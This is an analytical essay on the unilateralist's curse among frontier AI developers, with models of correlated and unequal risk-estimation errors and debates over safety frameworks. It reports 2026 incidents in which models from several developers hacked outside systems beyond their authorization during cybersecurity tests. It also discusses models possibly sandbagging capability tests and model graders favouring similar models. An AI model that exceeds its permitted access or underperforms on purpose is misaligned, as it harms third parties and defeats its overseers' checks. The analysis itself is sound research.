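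Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where he thinks people widely understand the potential harms and altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". Leading scientists disagree about how dangerous the most advanced AI systems would be, so the potential harms of AI are not widely understood. Altruists acting alone could still be a minor factor in AI, in which case most of the danger would come from developers with other motives.

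## The view that the danger lies in private gain or shared overconfidence

Some critics think developers do most of the harm knowingly, for private gain. Others accept that developers make well-meaning mistakes, but think they all err in the same direction. Either way, comparing estimates would help much less than the simple model suggests. In the five-developer example, if all the estimates are one unit too high, the harmful step goes ahead half the time even after pooling, instead of about 1% of the time.

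### Small increments of risk

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, covers the arguments for and against blaming private gain. It began when Sharpe (2025) argued in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* for holding off on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every domain while being faster and cheaper. He thought many people might privately consider the race mad, yet nobody wanted to urge caution while others pushed ahead. Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, agreed in the comments that developers face a coordination problem. Shulman's opponent, whom Sharpe addresses as Matthew, is almost certainly Matthew Barnett, who started the AI company Mechanize and defends similar views elsewhere on the forum.

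Shulman's argument depends on how much of the danger a developer attributes to its own actions. If AI wipes out humanity, a developer's leaders die whether they or a rival built it. So if they expect a rival to go ahead, they weigh the full advantage of being first against only the marginal risk, which is the risk they would add to what the rival already poses.

Suppose that a rival's project carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a second developer can overtake it by cutting safety work, which raises the chance to 12%. The second developer counts this as two points of extra risk. The rival can then retake the lead by raising the chance to 14%. After five such moves the chance is 20%, though nobody ever decided to add more than two points. (The figures are only an illustration, since Shulman gives none for the increments.)

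The advantages of being first can be very large. Shulman writes that a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money selling access to them while its competitors earn 50% margins. Leaders who expect AGI soon also worry about who will control it. In Shulman's account, Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leadership might do with that power. States have similar fears about each other.

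This argument doesn't require anyone to misjudge the step. Sharpe gives the example of two people who agree that pressing a button has a 10% chance of killing them both. If they survive, whoever pressed it gets $1 million, and the next press is more dangerous. Suppose each values their own life at $6 million. On the first press, the person pressing expects to gain $900,000 and lose $600,000, so pressing looks worthwhile. But the pair's combined expected loss is $1.2 million, which is more than the expected gain. If each is sure that the other is about to press, waiting avoids none of the risk and gives up the money, so each does better by pressing first, however much they value their lives.

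Companies have knowingly taken harmful steps. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers knew about and downplayed flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies are still giants in competitive industries, so competition doesn't reliably eliminate companies that cut corners. But an AI catastrophe could kill the people who caused it, so they have a reason to be careful that Volkswagen's managers lacked.

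Honest disagreement still matters in Shulman's account, because the least worried developer takes a high risk without any pressure from rivals, and every other developer then measures its own added risk from that level. If one developer sincerely underestimates the danger and starts at 20% in the example above, the same five moves end at 30%. An overoptimistic developer therefore does harm both by taking the step itself, as in the original model, and by making the other developers' steps look smaller to them.

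Shulman thinks most company leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they approach it, and that competition prevents this. He doesn't claim that developers secretly want AI development to stop. He himself puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more and still opposes a permanent ban.

### The reply that developers are not trapped

Barnett grants that AI would advance more slowly without competition, and that a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy. But he denies that the best pace for society is meaningfully slower than the actual one. The people who build AI would share in both its benefits and any catastrophe, so he thinks their private incentives already reflect much of what matters to everyone else. He sees executives such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as conventional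 businesspeople who want profits and don't crave dominance enough to accept a much higher risk of extinction for it. Some incentives also favor too much caution, since a politician who restricts AI may get credit for it while slower progress harms the whole world.

A developer's leaders bear only their own small share of a catastrophe. Someone who values their life at $10 million would accept a 1% chance of dying for anything above $100,000. If the 1% is a chance that all eight billion people die, the expected loss at the same value per life is $800 trillion. Leaders who care only about themselves could therefore take risks that are terrible for everyone else. But they would also ignore most of the benefits to other people, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that AI is advancing too fast. Whether it is depends on the true value of the step.

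Barnett adds that the curse is mainly a worry when the true value is negative, but a developer has to decide before it knows whether the value is negative.

He also warns of a reverse curse if regulators can veto good projects. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis 2020) makes the same point about vetoes in general. In the five-developer example, suppose each developer could veto a step worth +1. In 58% of cases, at least one would underrate the step enough to block it, which mirrors the original result. A step worth −1 would get past all five only once in ten thousand times.

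Such a veto is harder to find in frontier AI. If one of the five developers with the most computing power declines to train a larger model, the other four still can, and a national regulator can stop only the developers within its reach. The United States comes closest to having a veto, because the companies behind all five are American, but it could not bind Chinese developers. For now, a single bold developer can do more to impose its judgment on the world than a single cautious one can.

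Barnett calls what remains a "rather ordinary disagreement over facts and values". He says other people think extinction is less likely than effective altruists do, or give more weight to AI's benefits. The public doesn't fit this description neatly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) cites a poll in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity, and another in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. These polls don't show how people weigh that danger against the benefits, and the public doesn't decide what developers build.

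The curse, too, arises from disagreement over facts when anyone can act alone, so this half of Barnett's diagnosis is compatible with it. Disagreement over values is a more serious problem for the model. Barnett thinks human extinction would be very bad but would not destroy everything of value, because he expects most future discoveries, relationships and joy to belong to digital minds. Someone who rejects this could agree with him on every probability and still disagree about whether a step is good or bad, so the two would not be estimating the same V*.

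Barnett proposed a test of whether developers want everyone to slow down but feel unable to do so alone. If they did, they would lobby for international measures to slow everyone, while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying, which suggested to him that they don't collectively want to go much slower. The test is sensible because it covers what developers ask of governments as well as what they do under pressure. But a developer might want a slowdown and not lobby for one because it thinks no agreement would hold. It might also lobby for restrictions mainly because they would hurt its rivals more than they would hurt it.

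Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that an agreement is so hard to reach. She notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and that all four are rich, clever and well connected. She asks what would stop them from arranging a mutual pause, including with China's leader, if they wanted one. Another essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring that racing is people's best selfish strategy just because they are racing. Developers who infer this may assume their rivals can't be persuaded and give up trying. Even if they judge the technology correctly, their most serious error might then be about whether their rivals are willing to stop.

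### Confidence that developers share

The second camp thinks developers do misjudge the danger, and that they share the misjudgment. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frameworks explain which dangerous capabilities each developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. They wrote the paper for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, but speak only for themselves. They think anyone who built superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster, but say readers can see the gaps in the frameworks without agreeing.

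Their central complaint is that the frameworks deal only with dangers the developers have already thought of. A developer picks a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests for it, and adds safeguards if a model comes close to having it. None of the five provides a way to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody listed or the tests missed. In mature industries, by contrast, people assume they have probably overlooked something important.

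Capability tests are one source of false confidence. They show what a model did during testing, but users may later get more out of it with better techniques, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. A test result is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, but Collman and colleagues find that several developers treat it as an upper limit. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, more than doubled. The critics reply that nobody knows whether a 1.5-fold increase could already cross a dangerous threshold.

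Their best example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk but left them out of its commitments because the capability was not yet well enough understood. Yet the same framework called for a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations carried substantial risk, and a limited understanding of persuasion is a poor reason to think its risk is small.

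Collman and colleagues want developers to quantify their beliefs. Each developer would estimate the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, and how often its tests raise false alarms or miss something. It would also state how much remaining risk it accepts and explain how it arrived at each figure. If the case for continuing rests on the benefits of AI, the developer should estimate those too. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. They accept guesses, provided the developer updates them.

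They suspect that developers avoid producing honest figures because the figures would look unacceptable and investors and policymakers would react. If so, private gain helps cause the overconfidence, and the two camps overlap.

Judging by their frameworks, the developers' best reply is that they allow for error by acting early. Google DeepMind planned alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reached a dangerous level, and it tested models with added tools to approximate what users might later build. Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous capability, and it committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. A developer could add that a stopping rule can work without an estimate of the total risk, just as a smoke alarm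 works without an estimate of the chance of fire.

This is a fair answer for the dangers on a developer's list but a much weaker one for others, because an early alarm helps only if someone is measuring the right thing. Even for listed dangers, the right safety margin depends on how often the tests miss something, which is one of the figures the critics asked for. Collman and colleagues also found that Anthropic had dropped a promise to plan its finances for a pause. Their critique covers frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, so later versions may have closed some of these gaps.

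Gaps in the frameworks don't by themselves show that the people who run the companies are overconfident. The critics infer that a developer that carries on must think the risk acceptably low. But it might think the risk high and carry on because it expects a rival to do the same, as in Shulman's argument. He counts Musk and Amodei among those who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more. Published estimates would help by showing how widely developers disagree, but they couldn't reveal an error that all the developers shared.

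### Where the views part

Much of the dispute depends on facts about developers and the steps they take. If AI developers make the same mistakes about risk, comparing estimates won't help much. If some judge risk worse than others, one poor judge may matter more than the number of developers. Later checks can catch a mistake only if scaling up AI involves more than a single yes-or-no decision. The good record of people who acted alone is less reassuring if developers can't reverse a step they have taken. The leaders Shulman describes would die whichever developer caused the catastrophe, but Musk's fear of Google makes sense only if it matters a great deal who succeeds. Barnett's lobbying test bears on what each developer has at stake and whether the stakes are the same for all. A developer also needs some idea of what its rivals believe to learn from their restraint or work out how much it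 is adding to the risk they pose.

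## Do AI developers make the same mistakes about risk?

The 58% in the five-developer example assumes that each developer might misjudge a harmful step independently of the others. That assumption is strange for AI developers, which train similar models on overlapping data, hire from one another and sometimes rely on the same outside firm for tests. If one of them underestimates a danger, the others may well have underestimated it too.

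A small change to the model allows for this by splitting each developer's estimation error in two:

error = √ρ × common + √(1−ρ) × private

The common error is a single draw that affects every developer alike, such as a misleading result they have all read. The private error is a separate draw for each developer. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep the standard deviation of the total error at 1 for any ρ, so each developer judges exactly as well as before and, alone, would still take the harmful step 16% of the time. Changing ρ changes only the correlation between the developers' errors. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, as in the original model, and at ρ = 1 all five developers make the same error.

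| Correlation (ρ) | Somebody acts | Majority vote favors the step | Pooled estimate favors the step | Somebody acts, if all are also one unit too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% | 1% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 6% | 5% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 10% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 50% |

The 41% is the chance that at least one developer goes ahead when ρ is 0.5, averaged over all the values the common error could take. If the common error is +1, it adds 0.71 to every estimate, so the typical developer estimates that a step worth −1 is worth −0.29. Each developer then has a 34% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. If the common error is −1, the chance that at least one goes ahead is only 4%.

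Correlation therefore weakens the curse, because developers who think alike have fewer separate chances to make a large enough mistake. But it also reduces the benefit of pooling their judgments. A majority vote lowers the chance of the harmful step by 55 percentage points when errors are independent, by about 30 points at ρ = 0.5, and not at all at ρ = 1, where all five developers vote the same way.

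The last column adds a bias that makes every developer overestimate the value of the step by one unit every time, whereas a common error is as likely to be too low as too high. Five independent developers then take the harmful step 97% of the time, and neither pooling nor a majority vote brings that below half, whatever the correlation. In a single decision, this bias is indistinguishable from an unlucky common error, but over many decisions common errors average out and the bias does not. A common error with a lasting cause, such as a mistaken theory of how models behave, acts like a bias for as long as people believe the theory.

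### Why separate judgments go wrong together

Voting researchers have struggled with the same problem, because Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes independent errors, as well as voters who are each right more often than not. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives an example in which each of 100,000 voters has a 51% chance of being right and the majority errs about once in eight billion votes, which would make it more reliable than any real electorate.

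Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the assumption of independence, and their objection holds even if the voters never talk to each other. Suppose that in late 2007 a government asks a group of economists, who can't communicate with each other, whether a recession is coming. They may still all be wrong because they have read the same figures, which make the banks look healthy, or because they use the same theory to interpret them. Bad weather could also correlate their errors by giving them all headaches. Krishna Ladha, whose work from the 1990s Dietrich and Spiekermann generalize, had already shown that shared information typically correlates voters' errors even when no voter directly influences another.

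They build on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If several events occur together more often than chance would explain, and none of them affects the others, they have a common cause, and they become independent once that cause is held fixed. The calculation above works this way because, for any given value of the common error, the remaining errors are independent and the original formula applies.

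Condorcet's conclusion still does not follow, because holding the common causes fixed means looking at one case with its particular evidence, and in that case the voters may be more likely to be wrong than right. In their later survey *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like a murderer caught on camera. Given the footage, the jurors' remaining errors are independent, but nearly all the jurors will convict.

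Their own theorem has a weaker condition on voters' accuracy. Each voter can have only a 30% chance of being right on some problems, as long as problems with a 70% chance are at least as common, and the same holds for every other pair of chances that add up to 100%. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but the chance of a correct majority levels off below 100%. Pooling has a similar limit in the five-developer example. At ρ = 0.5, pooling five estimates leaves a 10% chance of taking the harmful step, and pooling a million would still leave 8%.

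So once a handful of developers have compared estimates, removing a shared cause of error would help more than consulting more developers affected by it. Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion is more likely to help because it gives people better evidence, although the classical theorem makes it look dangerous because it also makes them less independent. A developer that shows its rivals an alarming test result makes their estimates more alike, but it may also correct a mistake they were all making.

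Imitation is more dangerous. The survey describes a model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. If voters are right 75% of the time on their own, the majority vote of a large group stays reliable only if each voter copies the leader less than a third of the time. If they copy more often, the majority repeats the leader's mistakes. A developer could become such a leader if it published a method for judging an AI model's safety and the others adopted it without looking for its flaws.

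### Shared staff, shared tests and the incidents of 2026

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between developers' estimates of risk, but one likely cause of it is that staff move between organizations. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Shortly before, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of developers' systems. METR had just investigated an incident at OpenAI, and Anthropic was planning to have it review incidents of its own. These two cases don't show how common such moves are, and moves can also reduce shared error, since a new employee may know about a mistake that a previous employer made.

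Developers also look for danger in similar ways. The five safety frameworks that Collman and colleagues criticized all concentrate on capabilities their developers had already listed, so a danger missing from one list could easily be missing from the others.

A series of break-ins in 2026 showed that developers' testing arrangements were closely connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One partner had built all the evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

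Meta disclosed a similar case in August. It happened during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). Meta attributed its model's internet access to a mistake by the evaluation partner, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May, also during an Irregular test. Kerns writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) that this test was apparently misconfigured too.

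For Meta and Google, Irregular is a common cause of the kind Dietrich and Spiekermann describe. Both developers depended on the firm to keep a test separate from the real world, so they could make the same mistake without either copying the other. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, until that month, Google was one of the only developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. But the break-ins had already happened, so the lack of a disclosure was no evidence that Google had avoided the others' mistake.

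Faulty test setups do not explain every incident. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Benton (2026) notes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of OpenAI agents also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

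A misconfigured test gives a model the opportunity to break into a company but does not explain why models from several developers took it. Similar training methods could be a second common cause. We can't tell from these incidents, because a model asked to hack something in a test is likely to hack real systems if the test isn't isolated from them. The disclosures also shouldn't be treated as independent evidence about how models behave, because errors by one or two evaluators may have led to most of them.

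These were failures of testing rather than misjudgments of risk, but developers base their judgments of risk partly on tests. A break-in can be noticed once somebody looks for it. But if a widely used evaluator's tests made dangerous models look harmless, every developer that relied on them would become too optimistic at the same time, and there might be no incident to reveal the error.

### Who builds and who leaves

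Shared evidence can make developers too optimistic or too pessimistic, but self-selection mostly makes them too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues noticed this when they asked who should vote on whether to take a step. Some people could have become able to take it but never developed the means because they had already decided it was a bad idea. A vote among those able to act leaves these people out, which skews the result toward action. Bostrom and colleagues also say that majority voting reduces systematic bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent, and selection biases them all in the same direction.

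The effect can be large even when nobody shares any evidence. Suppose that potential developers' errors about a step worth −1 are independent, that only those with above-average estimates build a company, and that their errors persist. The average developer then overestimates the step's value by 0.8. At least one of five such developers takes the step 85% of the time, compared with 58% without the selection, and a majority of them votes for it 19% of the time instead of 3%. The real filter is surely less strict, since people start AI companies for many reasons and can change their minds afterwards.

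A similar filter may operate on employees. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urged researchers he had trained, and those who had trained on his work, to quit if they put safety first. He recalled playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he called this motivated reasoning. Everyone who loves working on AI has the same motive to reason this way, whichever developer employs them, so it is a plausible source of errors shared across developers.

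If worried employees take Bengio's advice, those who remain will be more optimistic on average. He concedes that people inside have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough. He suggests they work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Whether these departures make the common error worse depends partly on whether developers still listen to the people who left. When Benton moved to an outside evaluator, Anthropic lost a worried employee, but he may now be able to correct mistakes at several developers.

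There is also good evidence that the filter is imperfect. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, important staff members who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Coxon said that others stayed out of a kind of fatalism. In his account, they had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spiraling out of control.

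People who stay for that reason have not underestimated the danger. The same may be true of company leaders, since Bengio writes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own. He adds that they don't act like leaders who believe they have a choice. The industry may select for willingness to build dangerous technology more than for a belief that it is safe. If so, the 85% figure applies to the wrong problem, and the employees' reasoning is closer to Shulman's argument about marginal risk.

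### When models supply the judgment

As developers hand more of their research to AI models, they take on the models' mistakes. Models from different developers already give similar answers about the danger of AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer to the same question was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

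The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models' did, although Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread a little. Newer models also agree with each other more closely than older ones do. Kauk doesn't regard the 241 models as independent judges. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and they probably echo published human estimates to some degree. A developer that consulted several models might therefore think it had found a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

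Agreement is evidence of shared error only when somebody knows the correct answer, so the models may still be right. If the true probability is 10%, the models are right and most of the researchers are mistaken.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability of yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation for people was typically 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

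The contrast is smaller than it looks, because each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both. Two forecasters who chose probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, would share no information or theory. On questions where yes and no are equally common, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, since both would be too low whenever the answer was yes and too high whenever it was no. A fair comparison would calculate the same correlation for individual people answering the same questions, which Spiro did not do.

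The combined forecast of Metaculus users allows a rough correction for error that nobody could have avoided. Its mean squared error on these questions was 0.084, about half that of the models. If that much of the models' error was unavoidable, their avoidable errors still have a correlation of roughly 0.6. This figure includes a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. That is not the same as optimism about AI, because yes can be the bad outcome. So the models seem to make many of the same mistakes, though all three are far behind current models.

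More capable models may not be more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. Agreement alone would not show this, because two very accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. Only agreement above 82% is a sign of shared error, and 91% would be halfway from there to complete overlap. Goel and colleagues make a correction of this kind, and they also count two different wrong answers as disagreement and take each model's confidence into account.

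Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

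Developers already depend on models for checks that people couldn't carry out. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but if Claude tends to overlook some kind of misconduct by Claude, the search would have missed it, and a rival's model might miss it too.

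If AI models come to do most of the analysis behind developers' estimates, the correlation between developers' errors could rise even if they exchange no staff or information. In the five-developer example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 weakens the curse, lowering the chance that somebody takes the harmful step from 51% to 30%. But developers would also be less able to catch one another's mistakes, and a majority vote would go wrong 14% of the time instead of 6%.

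It isn't clear that people who use AI models absorb the models' biases. Spiro found that Metaculus forecasts moved toward the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared, but a general movement toward the truth explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and skilled forecasters are probably the people least likely to copy a chatbot. A developer whose models write the analysis differs from these forecasters because it starts from the models' view.

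### Measuring a shared error

A common error shifts all the developers' estimates by the same amount, so comparing the estimates can't reveal it. Suppose five developers published their estimates of a step's value, and these had a standard deviation of 0.71. That spread would fit the case above where ρ is 0.5, but it would fit equally well if there were no common error and each developer judged more accurately than in that case. Developers deciding by majority vote would take a step worth −1 about 11% of the time in the first case and about 0.4% of the time in the second.

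To tell these cases apart, somebody has to compare the estimates with what happens. Before each new model, every developer could forecast the same set of results that will soon be known, such as the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities or how often outside testers get around its safeguards. After enough forecasts, the average error would show any bias the developers share. The correlation between their errors, corrected for surprises nobody could have foreseen, would show how much of the remaining error they share.

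Another method would be for an outside body to give several developers' testing teams the same models, each with a planted flaw known only to that body. If each team missed a fifth of the flaws and their mistakes were unrelated, any two teams would both miss about 4% of them. If two teams both missed the same 15%, each would have missed most of the flaws that the other missed. The same exercise would work for the models that developers use as checkers, and it could compare developers' teams with outsiders who use different methods.

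Without such measurements, it is hard to rule out any correlation between about 0.2 and 0.8. Throughout that range, the five developers take the harmful step at least twice as often when any one can act alone as when a majority decides, so shared error is not a good reason to ignore the curse. Good results on forecasts and planted flaws would not show that developers are right about catastrophe, because they could predict every test score accurately and still share a false belief about what a model will do once people can no longer control it.

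## Do developers judge risk equally well?

Developers whose mistakes are unrelated can still differ in how large their mistakes usually are, but the simple model draws every error from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose instead that four of the five developers are careful, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fifth is careless, with a standard deviation of 2. The average variance (the square of the standard deviation) is still 1, so the group is as error-prone overall as before.

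When a step is worth −1, a careful developer takes it only if it overestimates the step's value by more than two standard deviations of its own error, which happens 2% of the time. The careless developer takes it after an overestimate of more than half a standard deviation of its own error, which happens 31% of the time. The probability that the four careful developers and the careless one all hold back is 0.977⁴ × 0.691, or 63%, so at least one takes the step 37% of the time. In those cases, the careless developer acts 84% of the time and acts alone 76% of the time.

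Since 37% is well below the original 58%, unequal errors might seem to make the curse milder. They do, but only for the less harmful steps:

| True value of the step | Five equal developers | Four careful, one careless | Of those cases, careless one among those acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 70% | 57% |
| −1 | 58% | 37% | 84% |
| −2 | 11% | 16% | 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 7% | practically all |

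The unequal group is ten times as likely as the equal group to take a step worth −3, and the developer that takes it is almost certainly the one with the least reliable judgment. That developer is unbiased, in that it underrates steps as often as it overrates them. But when it passes up a good step, another developer nearly always takes it, so only its optimistic mistakes matter much.

The number of developers therefore matters less than who they are. The chance of the −1 step would fall from 37% to 35% if one of the careful developers left the group, but to 9% if the careless one left.

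A careless developer that reasoned from the decisive case would almost never act. Suppose the true values of steps follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the other four developers act naively. The careless developer should go ahead only if its estimate is above about 27, which is more than thirteen times its typical error. A careful developer in the same group needs an estimate above only about 1.3. But a developer can apply the stricter rule only if it knows it is a poor judge.

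### Giving better judges more weight

In a vote, a group can make use of differences in ability. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in how well they can identify the right choice. If they judge independently, the answer is a weighted majority, which Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, also derived. A voter who is right with probability p gets a weight proportional to

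log [p / (1 − p)]

Someone who does no better than a coin toss gets no weight, and Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because a yes from that person is evidence that the right answer is no.

Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If each member has one vote, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, so the group would do better to let one of the two stronger members decide alone. Under the optimal weights, the two stronger members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. This raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%.

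An ordinary majority vote is good enough for the four careful developers and the careless one. It cuts the chance of the −1 step from 37% to about 0.1%, because the careless developer's vote decides the outcome only when the other four are tied. Giving the careful developers more weight matters more if the group averages its estimates. A simple average favors the step 1.3% of the time, while an average that gives each careful estimate sixteen times the weight of the careless one favors it about 0.003% of the time.

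Poor judges can make even a vote less reliable. Feld and Grofman note that the practical question is often whether adding particular people will help or hurt. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that an unweighted majority can become no more reliable than a coin toss if each newcomer is a much worse judge than the last. If votes are weighted correctly, a newcomer does no harm. But when anyone can act alone, every newcomer makes harmful steps more likely, and poor judges increase the risk most.

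It is hard to know who judges well. Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility of giving a vote to everyone whose ability to evaluate the step passes some threshold, including people who couldn't take it themselves. They don't say who would set the threshold. AI developers probably wouldn't agree on one, since each could argue that its own methods were best.

### The developer furthest ahead

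The developer that acts could also know the most about the risk. If its model is more capable than anyone else's, it can test that model while its rivals have to guess. This advantage may be growing. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

A leading developer can become more cautious because of what it learns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The index lists Mythos among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions.

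Suppose the leader is a careful developer, its four rivals are careless because they have never seen the model, and the step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The leader's decision to go ahead is then 43-to-1 evidence that the step is good. Each rival's restraint is only 2.2-to-1 evidence that it is bad, but the four together provide 25-to-1 evidence. The combined odds are still 1.7 to 1 that the step is good. If the rivals' errors had a standard deviation of 1, the combined odds would be 18 to 1 that it is bad. So a leader should overrule four independent rivals only if it knows far more than they do. It can be bolder if the rivals share most of their errors or held back for reasons unrelated to risk.

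Motivated reasoning can cancel the leader's advantage. A company that has spent years building a model wants to believe that the model is safe, which biases its estimate, and better tests don't necessarily remove that bias. With a bias of half a unit, the leader wrongly takes a step worth −1 16% of the time, as often as an unbiased developer with errors twice as large. With a bias of three-quarters of a unit, it does no better than the careless developer. For a step worth −2, a leader with the half-unit bias goes ahead only 0.1% of the time, compared with 2% for the ordinary developer. Good information is therefore most useful when the harm is large relative to the bias.

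Bias also changes how much outsiders can learn from the leader's choice. If the leader has a half-unit bias toward going ahead, its decision to do so is evidence of only about 6 to 1 in favor of the step, compared with 43 to 1 without the bias. If it holds back despite that bias, its decision is evidence of more than 600 to 1 against the step.

Outsiders could check for such a bias if they saw the same evidence, but they rarely see it. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that external testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use", so until then it had to rely largely on its own assessment.

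### How the developers compare

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest independent comparison of developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, the institute behind it, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, gathered public evidence and companies' survey responses up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades but did not publish the individual ones.

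| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

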